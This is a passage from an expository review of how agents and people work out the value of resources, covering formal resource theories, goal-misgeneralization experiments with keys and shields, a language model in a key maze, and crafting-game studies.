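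*Distributed Decisions* describes the proposal as "just an intuitive story". To make it rigorous, Wentworth needs to prove that the surviving summaries add up across decisions, as money does. *Maxent and Abstractions* offers two partial arguments for this. The first, which Wentworth calls hand-wavy, is that as information passes along a chain, everything except the preserved quantities becomes as random as possible. This doesn't show that the preserved quantities are sums of local parts. The second argument uses a method that repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, which erases everything except information that many variables share. It produces sums of local parts, but with some exceptional terms, and it isn't clear that the two methods preserve the same information in realistic, finite systems.

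A reader of *Distributed Decisions* pointed out that resources get used up, whereas these summaries are supposed to last. Wentworth, who evidently wrote the reply, shared most of these doubts. He conceded that a resource must be more than a well-preserved summary, that the definition probably also needs a condition about control or ownership, and that it was unclear over what distance the summary had to survive. The proposal therefore doesn't solve the measuring stick problem, and the series moves on to another subject. In a later exchange included in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the mathematics to finite approximations.

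*Natural Abstraction*, a later attempt by someone else, examines what information agents with many different goals would all prefer to have. Very weak preferences of this kind exist under weak conditions. Strong ones exist only in some environments, and sometimes only for agents at certain levels of capability. Like Turner's theorems about power, which it draws on, this work considers many possible goals instead of one known goal. It also concerns information rather than things like dax, so it doesn't provide the program Wentworth asked for.

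### What can turn into what

Physicists can compare resources without specifying a goal. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, start from a list of "free" operations, which an agent can perform as often as it likes. One thing ranks at least as high as another if free operations can turn the first into the second. For example, free operations can cool a body that is hotter than its surroundings but can't reheat it, so the hot body, which can drive an engine, ranks above the cooled one.

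What counts as a resource depends on which operations are already available. Two laboratories that share a pair of entangled particles can use it to transmit a quantum state, even if they can otherwise exchange only ordinary messages. The pair is valuable because the laboratories have no direct way to send quantum states. If they had one, they could make as many entangled pairs as they liked.

If the free operations in the token world are following the recipes and throwing things away, a dax and a fep together rank above a blick, and a dax with two fep ranks above a toma. A dax alone ranks neither above nor below a fep, because no recipe turns one into the other.

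Coecke and colleagues define the conversion rate from x to y as the most units of y obtainable per unit of x when converting in bulk:

$R(x \to y) = \sup\left\{\dfrac{m}{n} : n \text{ units of } x \text{ convert into } m \text{ units of } y\right\}.$

A pair of one dax and one fep has a rate into tomas of 1/2. One pair isn't enough to make a toma, but two pairs make one, with a dax left over. This rate is the same for large piles of any size, while marginal values depend on how much of each item the agent already has.

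No number of dax will produce a fep, so by this definition the rate from dax to fep is 0. The rate from fep to dax is also 0, so the two rates don't determine how many dax an agent should accept for a fep. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (Fritz, 2015) uses a slightly different definition, under which dax and fep have no rate if the agent can't throw tokens away. However, a goal does provide an exchange rate when the agent has 10 dax and 16 fep. For example, if a blick scores 3 and a toma scores 5, the rate is two dax per fep.

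The theory does allow prices, as long as no free conversion ever turns something cheaper into something dearer. If d, f, b and t are the prices of a dax, a fep, a blick and a toma, and the price of a bundle is the sum of its parts, the recipes require

$d + f \ge b, \qquad d + 2f \ge t.$

These are the conditions on the buyer's offer in linear programming, except that the products' prices replace their scores. Since no goal fixes the scores, a great many price lists satisfy them. Fritz proved that the best bulk rate from x to y is the lowest ratio of their prices on any permitted list:

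$R(x \to y) = \inf_{p} \dfrac{p(x)}{p(y)}.$

The theorem assumes that the agent can discard both things, and it allows a small extra supply of other items that becomes negligible at large quantities. For the pair and the toma, the ratio (d + f)/(d + 2f) is lowest when d = 0, where it equals 1/2 as before. For a dax and a fep, a list with d = 0 and f = 1 gives a ratio of 0.

Fritz also worked out when everything has essentially one set of relative values. Roughly, this happens when converting a large amount of x into y and back loses almost nothing. Suppose a free machine could turn one fep into two dax and back. A fep would then be worth two dax whatever the scores were, because the agent could always swap them. With scores of 4 and 5, the agent would turn two of its 16 fep into four dax and make 14 blicks for 56 points, instead of the 46 it could get without the machine.

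So an observer can sometimes find an exchange rate without knowing the goal. But the machine would not show that dax or fep was worth having, since an agent that wanted only wugs would have no use for either. Fritz acknowledges that convertibility can't define a resource, because defining resources as things that can turn into other resources would be circular. The mathematics covers everything in the environment, including pollution, and would also cover wugs.

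### Cases that are hard to classify

These theories suggest that a resource could be defined as something that converts into other things, something that increases the number of states an agent can reach (measured by empowerment), or something that helps on average across many goals (measured by POWER). Each definition fits some familiar kinds of resource poorly.

One reader of Wentworth's post observed that a resource controlled by an enemy makes an agent's prospects worse. Suppose a rival gets a dax and uses it to make a toma with two of the agent's 16 fep. The agent still has its own ten dax, but its possible bundles fall from 60 to 54, and with scores of 3 and 5 its best score falls from 42 to 38. An observer using conversion misses this unless it treats the agent's dax and the rival's dax as different items. An observer using reachable states or average usefulness can account for it,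 but only by predicting what the rival will do with the dax, which may require knowing the rival's goal.

Knowledge causes a different problem. Another reader asked whether someone about to start a project has resources if they understand the world extremely well but have no money, equipment or contacts. For an agent with 10 dax and 16 fep that can already make blicks, learning to make tomas raises the best score from 30 points to 42. The recipe is worth 12 points, more than any single dax or fep, but a second copy is worth nothing. Similarly, Coecke and colleagues say that a group with two experts in a subject is no more proficient than a group with one. Knowledge therefore doesn't add up as money does. People can also share it without losing it.

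Empowerment and POWER can assign no value to knowledge. If an observer calculates them from the true rules, all 60 bundles count as reachable even before the agent learns the recipe, because some sequence of actions leads to each one. Learning the recipe then increases neither measure. If the observer uses the agent's own model of the rules, the recipe raises the number of reachable bundles from 11 to 60, which increases empowerment by 2.45 bits.

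One reader thought a screwdriver belonged in a different category from dollars and fuel, because using it doesn't use it up. Coecke and colleagues include such items in their theory and call them catalysts. A catalyst makes a conversion possible and is still there afterwards. If making tomas required a reusable mould, the mould by itself would convert into nothing useful, just like a wug. It also wouldn't change Fritz's bulk rates, because the negligible extra supply could include a mould. Yet for an agent without one, the first mould would be worth 12 points, and it would raise the number of possible bundles from 11 to 60 even under the true rules.

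Conversion works less well than the other two definitions for items with sharply diminishing returns. If the agent can throw things away, a hundred dax always rank at least as high as ninety-nine. Counting reachable states works better, since with 16 fep, the seventeenth dax adds no new bundles. But an agent that wanted only tomas would have enough dax after eight. Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about how much this matters. One noted that almost every resource has diminishing returns for people. Another replied that a measure doesn't need evenly spaced units, as long as more is never worse. That is enough for ranking options, but an agent that wants to trade also needs to know how much each additional unit is worth.

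Finally, suppose a new item, a gub, can be turned into a zop, and only one goal in a hundred gives any points for zops. Conversion ranks a gub above a zop but doesn't show whether either is worth having. One gub would double the number of possible bundles, adding one bit of empowerment, about seven times as much as another dax would add. If that one goal gives 5 points for a zop and all hundred goals are equally likely, the gub is worth an average of only 0.05 points. An agent that doesn't know its goal should use the average, but an agent that wants only zops needs gubs more than anything else. People use the word "resource" both for what would help a particular agent and for what would help most agents, and no single definition gives the right answer for both.

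### What an observer has to supply

To identify an agent's resources, an observer must first decide what counts as part of the agent. If a company's marketing department pays its factory for samples, the factory gains money and the marketing department loses it, but the company's total doesn't change. Wentworth notes that drivers often think of the car as part of themselves, in which case the car, like their legs, is not a resource. The observer must also specify what the agent can do without using up any resources, as the example of the two laboratories shows.

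The observer also needs a set of possible goals, even if it contains only one. The observer can tell from the recipes alone that dax and fep can help make something and wugs can't, but working out an exchange rate usually requires scores and, if there are several goals, their probabilities. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested that some agents might care about the path they take, and such an agent could value quite different things from one that cares only about the outcome.

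Whether something is a resource also depends on the agent's time horizon, since an extra dax is useless to an agent with no time to use it. Wentworth asked, without answering, how far a summary must survive, which is partly a question about the horizon. A reader of *Distributed Decisions* pointed out that the actions that built a house affect the world through the house while it stands, but eventually the house will be gone and leave no trace of them.

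An AI system in an unfamiliar game usually has an easier task than Wentworth's observer. It knows which moves are its own, and the instructions often give it a goal and a turn limit. It may still have to discover the recipes, and in some games the goal, but it doesn't need a definition of "resource" that works for every possible agent.

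## Values carried over from training and values worked out afresh

The most informative way to tell stored values from recomputed ones is to take something that was useful in training and make it useless. Researchers have done this with keys and shields in small games, and once with a key in a maze given to a language model.

### What an agent can keep from training

Suppose an agent has trained only on piles of 6 dax and 16 fep, with 3 points for a blick and 5 for a toma. Dax are scarce in these piles, and one more is always worth 5 points. The simplest thing the agent could learn is that a dax is worth 5 points. If it learned this, it would still give up points for another dax when given a pile of 20, where another one is worth nothing.

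A value function over whole piles is better to keep. If the agent had trained on piles of many sizes, it would value 20 dax and 21 dax equally and stop collecting. But those values hold only for the scores and recipes used in training. A neural network also has to extend its values to things it has never seen, and it may do so based on their appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the line was in its way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

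To recompute an item's value, an agent needs a goal and a model of the rules. It compares the best plan it can make with what it has to the best plan it could make with one more of the item. The calculation doesn't use the item's name or appearance. The drawback is that the agent has to learn the rules first and then plan twice for each item.

Successor features are a compromise. For each plan it knows, the agent keeps a prediction of what the plan will produce, and it multiplies this by whatever the products currently score:

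$\psi^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\big], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \psi^{\pi}(s)\cdot w.$

Here $\phi_t$ lists what the agent makes at step t under plan π, and w lists the scores. Suppose the agent always follows the plan that was best when a blick scored 3 and a toma 5. Without discounting, it predicts that 10 dax and 16 fep will yield 4 blicks and 6 tomas, and that 11 dax and 16 fep will yield 6 blicks and 5 tomas. The extra dax adds two blicks and removes one toma, which is worth 6 − 5 = 1 point under the old scores and 8 − 5 = 3 points if a blick comes to score 4. Both values are correct for that plan, and the agent doesn't have to plan again to get the second.

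The method fails when the new goal calls for a different plan. If only blicks count, at one point each, the same predictions give a dax a value of 2 points and a fep a value of −1, because the agent is still making tomas. The right values are 1 and 0. The agent can fix this if it has also stored a plan that makes only blicks, and if it uses whichever stored plan scores better for each pile. This fix doesn't work when the recipes change. If a toma came to need three fep, the six tomas in the agent's prediction would take 18 fep, and it has only 16.

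| What the agent keeps | New quantities | New scores | New recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price for each item | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| A value function over piles | Right for piles like those in training | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| Successor features | Right for piles like those in training | Right if a stored plan suits them | Usually wrong |
| The recipes, used for planning | Right | Right | Right once it has learned them |

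An experiment that changes only the quantities of items can reveal whether an AI system assigns an item a fixed value regardless of quantity, but it can't distinguish planning from a value function trained on enough different quantities.

### Borrowing a structure

All of these methods need some experience with the item or its rules, but people often value a new thing before they have any. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a child with a first email account whose parent says the password is like a key. The child can conclude that a similar password won't work, that clicking the login button without a password is pointless, and that the password is worth guarding.

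They treat an analogy as a mapping between two Markov decision processes. One function, f, pairs the states, so that a locked door and no key corresponds to being logged out without the password. Another, g, pairs the actions, so that picking up the key corresponds to recalling the password. If each state has one counterpart, the mapping preserves the rules when

$T_{\text{new}}\big(f(s),\, g_s(a),\, f(s')\big) = T_{\text{old}}(s, a, s'),$

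where T is the probability that an action leads from one state to another. When this holds throughout and the rewards match too, the best policy in the old environment is also the best in the new one. Most analogies hold only in part. Nobody turns a password in a lock, for instance.

An agent that understood keys and chests could use that knowledge to value dax it had never seen before. Opening a chest uses up one key and one chest, just as making a blick uses up one dax and one fep. If the agent has 10 dax and 16 fep, the analogy implies that six fep are surplus, which is right if only blicks score points. But nothing in the game of keys and chests corresponds to a toma. When a blick scores 3 points and a toma scores 5, another fep is worth 2 points, so the analogy gives the wrong answer. The password can mislead in a similar way, because logging in doesn't use up the password and there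 is no reason to collect spares.

An analogy mixes the two kinds of value, because the agent takes the structure from memory but works out afresh which item plays which part. Nagy and colleagues argue that people have to save effort in this way because building a model of a new situation takes effort, as does planning with it. In their formal version, a person picks the internal model that leads to the best results in the real world, provided that the person can manage the combined effort of building it and planning with it. They suggest that people keep a library of reusable fragments such as "door" and "clock". This is a theoretical sketch, and whether people or AI systems value new items this way remains to be tested.

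### What a capable agent must know

An agent that recomputes values needs a model of the rules. *General agents contain world models* proves that some agents must have one, even if nobody designed it in. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the rules never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as an instruction, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

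Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$\sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$

The proof uses questions with two incompatible options. Suppose a lever releases a dax with unknown probability. The experimenter asks the agent either to press a red button and then get a dax on at most k of its next ten pulls, or to press a blue button and then get one on more than k of them. A competent agent picks the option more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.7, it should choose blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The point where it switches reveals the probability, even if the agent never represented the number 0.7 anywhere.

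For a probability of P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 with goals of 101 sub-goals and at most 0.0075 with 10,001. For a rare event with P = 0.01 and 101 sub-goals, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a quite capable agent could still know nothing about a recipe that works one time in a hundred. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model.

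Real agents rarely succeed at every goal of a given length, so the researchers tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still inferred the environment's rules from the agents' choices with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent that randomises must still learn the environment's rules, though its choices reveal them less precisely, and the result holds only if its failure rate is below one half.

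Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, think the demand for uniform competence is unrealistic. They proved that an imperfect agent that looks only at its current state can't keep to any fixed failure rate on goals of every length, because small losses compound. If an agent does 1% worse than the best possible on each sub-goal, its chance of completing 69 of them is half the best possible. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals built around making blicks, its choices reveal how reliably dax and fep make a blick, even if it is completely wrong about tomas. Such an agent would know that dax and fep are useful but still misjudge their value. The test compares the answer with the true probability, so it suits an examiner who already knows the rules.

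The original theorem leaves a similar gap. An agent that meets its conditions contains enough information to work out what a dax is worth for any goal, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent does so, or that it uses the model for planning. The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar environment, not new environments, which the paper argues require strictly more knowledge. An agent that knew every old recipe could fail once tomas required three fep. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that have learned to pursue only one goal, and most of the agents that researchers have observed hoarding are of this kind.

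### When keys and shields stop being useful

In the game with keys and chests, an agent with enough time can open chests until it runs out of either keys or chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version with 3 keys and 10 chests for training, and another with 10 keys and 3 chests for testing. In training, each key lets the agent open another chest. In the test, keys after the third are worth nothing because there are no more chests to open, just as the shadow price of a dax falls to zero when the agent has more daxes than its best plan uses.

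In the original 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agents seem to have hoarded keys because of how keys look. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened. An agent planning with the correct rules would never do this, but one that heads for anything key-shaped would. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because the agent gets keys more often than it opens chests.

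The shield experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* used a 14-by-14 grid that started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the encounter destroyed both the shield and the monster. The agent therefore needed at most five shields, although it could carry ten, and it needed none once all the monsters were gone.

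The agents that took too many shields in the 200-step test had trained on episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters are almost always present that early, so these agents could do well in training by always preferring shields to apples. Even so, they didn't ignore apples completely in the test. Once agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes had destroyed the monsters, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they had stopped looking for shields.

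The short episodes contained the information needed to get this right, since the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. But mistakes about shields lowered their scores so little that training put almost no pressure on them to learn the difference.

Another game from the same paper led to the opposite mistake, in which agents undervalued something they should have kept. Chopping a tree earned one point, and new trees appeared more often when more were standing. The chance of a new tree was about 29% per step with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The last tree was therefore worth far more standing than chopped. While the agent was still clumsy, trees were always plentiful, and chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some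 standing. The rules had stayed the same, but the agent's own progress had made trees scarce, so the value it had learned to place on chopping them was no longer correct.

Information can become useless too. The researchers showed Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then did a sum. Gopher asked the right number of questions when a new sum had one or three unknowns. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, even though its instructions were to answer once it had all the values. The model's weights didn't change, so the habit came from the examples in the prompt.

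### Training on levels where the item is useless

Including such situations in training can help, and sometimes very few are enough. In the platform game CoinRun, agents had learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In a maze where the cheese was always near the upper right corner, they had to vary its location across a fairly large region before agents stopped relying on its position.

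Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels with surplus keys from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents trained on a fixed mix of levels hoarded keys unless about one in ten levels had a surplus. At lower shares, the agents still did well on the ordinary levels, which made up nearly all of their training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent currently does worst compared with what is possible. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the return that the policy gets:

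$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$

An adversary repeatedly picks levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. The aim is to minimize the agent's largest regret on any level. On a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that hoards keys has almost no regret. On a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it wastes time collecting 7 useless keys, so the adversary will choose more levels like that.

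In theory this solves the problem. A policy that acted optimally on every level would have zero regret. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, however rare the level was in the original mix. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that the agent can see which level it is on, and that the reward is correct even in unusual cases.

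In practice, the results depended on how the adversary found levels and how it measured regret. A simple adversary replays the highest-regret levels it has found. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits them to make similar levels. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return for each level, it prevented the misplaced goals in all three of their games, even when only one training level in 100,000 revealed the difference between the intended and misplaced goals. In a game about cheese in a corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels revealed this difference, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

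ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it used an estimate of the best possible return instead of the true value. The estimate was the highest return that any attempt at the level had achieved so far. Suppose an agent has never opened more than one of three chests on a level and now opens one every time. Its estimated regret, the gap between this estimate and its current return, is zero, although it could open two more chests. Levels with surplus keys have few chests, so the agent seldom opens all of them by luck, and the adversary passes over the levels that would teach the agent the most. The designer can avoid this by solving each level in advance, but that requires already knowing how valuable a key is.

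Neither remedy shows that the agent now works out values for itself, since it may only have learned a longer rule, to collect keys while there are chests left to open. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the trained agent with a new item that serves the same purpose as keys.

### What earlier tasks leave behind

Most of these agents learned one game, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn one task and then another. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object. Afterwards they had each agent choose between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

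The choices were surprisingly consistent. After scoring each object from some of an agent's choices, Brown and Young could predict which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose by colour, so which feature determines an object's value to an agent seems to depend on the training and the objects.

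Values from the first task lasted through the second, even for features that the second task never rewarded. When both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object is worth the sum of its features. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object changes the feature values w to

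$w_{\text{new}} = w + \dfrac{v - \phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$

where φ marks the object's features and v is the value it needs before training has no further effect. Suppose v is 4 and all features start at zero. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. A red diamond is then already worth 2, so training on red diamonds adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamond. Red is now worth 3, cross 2 and diamond 1. Offered a black cross and a black diamond, the agent will choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded diamonds.

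Brown and Young fitted the full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, only to agents trained on one task, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the tasks did almost as well, so the order matters less than this example might suggest. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one kind of maze.

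The objects in these mazes were also final goals, not means. The experiment therefore shows how training leaves values attached to shapes and colours, but not that the same happens with resources. If resources work the same way, an agent that has learned to want keys in one game will bring some of that preference into the next, and training on the second game may never fully remove it. Brown and Young are interested in the question partly because language models also go through several stages of training.

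### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B with a useless key. They gave it the maze as text, with letters for the agent, the goal, the key and the door. The model could see the whole maze, chose one move at a time, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It picked up the key automatically by entering the key's square. The researchers ran 100 trials with a locked door in the way and 100 with the door removed. They also ran 100 pairs of trials in a maze with two equally short paths, where one trial in each pair had a key on one of the paths and the other had no key.

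| Maze | Reached the goal | Moves on a shortest path | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the runs without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. Random wrong moves might do that about half the time, depending on the layout. Wrong moves were rare, though, so only about 2% of all moves were both wrong and towards the key.

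In the maze with two paths, taking the key wasn't a mistake, because both paths were equally good. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it, so it may have preferred that path for some other reason. In other mazes, they found that rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly affect the model's performance. This is evidence against a general bias towards some directions, but the model could still prefer one of two equally good paths. The model reached the goal in about four fewer runs per hundred when the key was present, which could easily be chance.

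Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because its training text describes so many games in which they matter. If so, the word triggers a value stored during training. The model might instead have picked up keys just in case, which can be reasonable when an agent is unsure what lies ahead and a detour in a small maze takes only a few steps. This explanation is weak here, because the model's input showed that there was no door and its instructions were to take as few steps as possible. Some pickups may also have been accidental, since the model only had to step on a key's square to collect it.

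The wording of the prompt is a more serious alternative explanation. The prompt explained at length how keys and doors work, gave a worked example containing both, and marked as important that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. A model that gives these instructions too much weight would fetch the key even if it had never read about a game. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by leaving out the instructions about keys, or by keeping them and renaming the item.

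The model's limits may also explain part of the result. GPT-OSS-20B is small, and Arghal and colleagues set it to a low level of reasoning because at higher levels it didn't finish on large, complicated grids. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. In ordinary mazes without keys, the reconstruction was blurry, and an average of 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. The model may therefore have sometimes misread the grid. But misreading alone would produce wrong moves in all directions, so it doesn't explain why so many went towards the key.

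A stronger model might do better on all these counts. Arghal and colleagues also tried the larger GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, but only on mazes with hidden squares and no keys. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen, so weak navigation wasn't limited to small models. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, stronger models almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help. But these models hadn't previously found the shortcut useful in the same tasks, so they had no habit to overcome.

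## Crafting games with and without meaningful names

Arghal and colleagues could have renamed the key to check whether the word "key" itself attracted their model. Researchers have done this with crafting games, in which players combine items to make new ones. An item is useful because of what it can make, and its name often suggests what that is. Someone who has never played can guess that metal will make more things than a UFO.

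### Little Alchemy 2

In the game Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and further steps lead to life, which combines with clay to make a human. The game has 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs make something. All ten pairs of starting elements work (an element can combine with itself), but a random pair becomes less likely to work as the player's collection grows.

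Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, measure an element's usefulness by counting the different elements it can make when combined with anything else in the game. A human leads to 83 others, including love and ninja, while an alien leads only to a UFO. They call this count empowerment, but it is much simpler than the measure of how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes, because it looks one step ahead and doesn't depend on what the player already has.

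In the token world, dax and fep would each score 2, because both go into blicks and tomas, and wugs would score 0. The count separates useful items from useless ones but doesn't show how much dax is worth relative to fep. Players of Little Alchemy 2 don't need to know relative values, because combining elements doesn't use them up, so a player who has made one human has no reason to make a second. The game tests whether players recognise what is useful, but not whether they know how much of it to get.

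### How people choose

Brändle and colleagues analysed three weeks of records from 29,493 players, who made about 4.7 million attempts. Nobody paid them or gave them a goal. The average player made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements, and nine players found all 720.

Players don't know the recipes, so they can't choose elements by their true counts. Brändle and colleagues instead estimated what a player could expect from the names. They represented each name as a list of numbers, learned from Wikipedia, that is similar for words with related meanings. They then trained two neural networks on part of the recipes. One predicted whether a pair would work and the other predicted what it would make. The expected usefulness of combining A and B is

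$E(A,B) = P(\text{works}) \sum_i P(\text{makes } i)\; n_i,$

where $n_i$ is roughly the number of elements that i can make. Suppose a player thinks that life and clay have a 50% chance of making something. If it works, the player expects a human with a probability of 80%, and otherwise something that leads to three elements. The pair's expected usefulness is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 3) = 33.5.

The main rival explanation was that players try whatever they have used least. After T attempts, an element that the player has used t times gets an uncertainty score of

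$U = \sqrt{\dfrac{\log T}{t+1}}.$

After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.1, and one the player has used nine times scores 0.7.

For each pair of elements that a player chose, Brändle and colleagues drew a random pair that the player could have chosen instead, and used a regression to see what distinguished the two. Expected usefulness had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22. The uncertainty result is less secure, because their method couldn't fully distinguish choosing uncertain elements from choosing at random.

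Part of the 0.38 may reflect a preference for pairs that work rather than for useful elements. A pair that makes nothing gives the player nothing to use in later combinations, so a player who only wanted pairs to work would also seem to favour useful elements. To rule this out, Brändle and colleagues compared successful pairs only with other successful pairs, and failures only with other failures. Usefulness, based on counts from the true recipes, still predicted players' choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it was useful, and to keep playing if they had just made something useful.

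### The same recipes without names

Brändle and colleagues then built two versions of an earlier game in the series, both with the same recipes and 345 elements to discover. Tiny Alchemy kept the names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels scrambled the pixels of each picture and used nonsense names such as "vode" and "flut". Players earned ten cents for each element they found and could stop at any time within two hours.

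| | Tiny Alchemy (meaningful) | Tiny Pixels (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on usefulness | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The difference between 89 and 28 elements partly reflects how long people played. Both groups found about one new element for every five to seven attempts, but those with scrambled pictures gave up much sooner. That rate is harder to sustain with a larger collection, so the names did help. The weights are better evidence of how people chose, and they show that the preference for useful elements disappeared without names.

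This result is the human baseline for inferring resources in an unfamiliar game. People preferred useful elements because they already knew, for example, that humans do more things than aliens, not because they had learned from the recipes which elements were useful. When they couldn't use such knowledge, they had no preference for useful elements.

People may still be able to work out usefulness without names. When a player of Tiny Pixels first makes a "vode", even perfect reasoning would reveal almost nothing about whether it will lead to 50 elements or none. Players have to learn this from experience. If a vode has made something in five out of ten attempts and a flut has failed in all ten, the vode is the better choice for the eleventh. Most people stopped after too few attempts to learn much about many elements this way.

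*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) describes a second experiment, with 1,243 people, that gave a similar result. Players combined up to three items, such as stones and branches, to make tools. Some saw pictures of the items and others saw abstract symbols, but the recipes were the same. People who played alone with symbols did about as well as a program that combined items at random, while those who played alone with pictures did clearly better than the program.

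Yaman and colleagues also found that after a success with pictures, people tended to try items with similar meanings, as someone might try blue paint on a log after red paint had worked. With symbols, they relied more on how the images looked and on which items they had used recently or used least. These habits don't help much when the symbols are arbitrary. A model that does no better than chance in a short crafting game without names is therefore not doing worse than most people.

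### Language models in Little Alchemy 2

Early comparisons favoured people. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared language models with children at designing new tools and discovering new causal structures. They concluded that models are good at imitating what people have already done, but may need more than text and images to innovate as a small child can. The full title of the journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, adds that models cannot do this "(Yet)".

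In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four models play Little Alchemy 2. Each model saw the rules, its current elements and a record of its attempts, and made 500 attempts per game.

| Player | Average elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

About 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts, so the comparison understates what people can do. It makes GPT-4o's result look closer to theirs than it was, and o1's lead over them look larger. The early stopping doesn't affect the comparison between o1 and the other models. o1 was the only one of the four trained to reason at length before answering.

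Pan and colleagues repeated the regression on the models' choices. Three of the models gave usefulness a weight near zero and chose mainly by uncertainty, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Making the models' choices more random led them to try more new pairs, but most of these failed. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, avoid repeats and look for elements that open up new possibilities raised its average only to 43, an increase that could be due to chance.

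Pan and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they trained a second network to break the activity in each layer into simpler features. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the one that best tracked usefulness was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model makes its choice before it has computed which elements are useful, which is why the paper's title includes "too fast".

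The researchers set each of these features to zero to test whether it affected behaviour. Removing the usefulness feature further lowered the weight the model gave to usefulness. Removing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so they couldn't analyse its strategy. Strengthening the features didn't help either.

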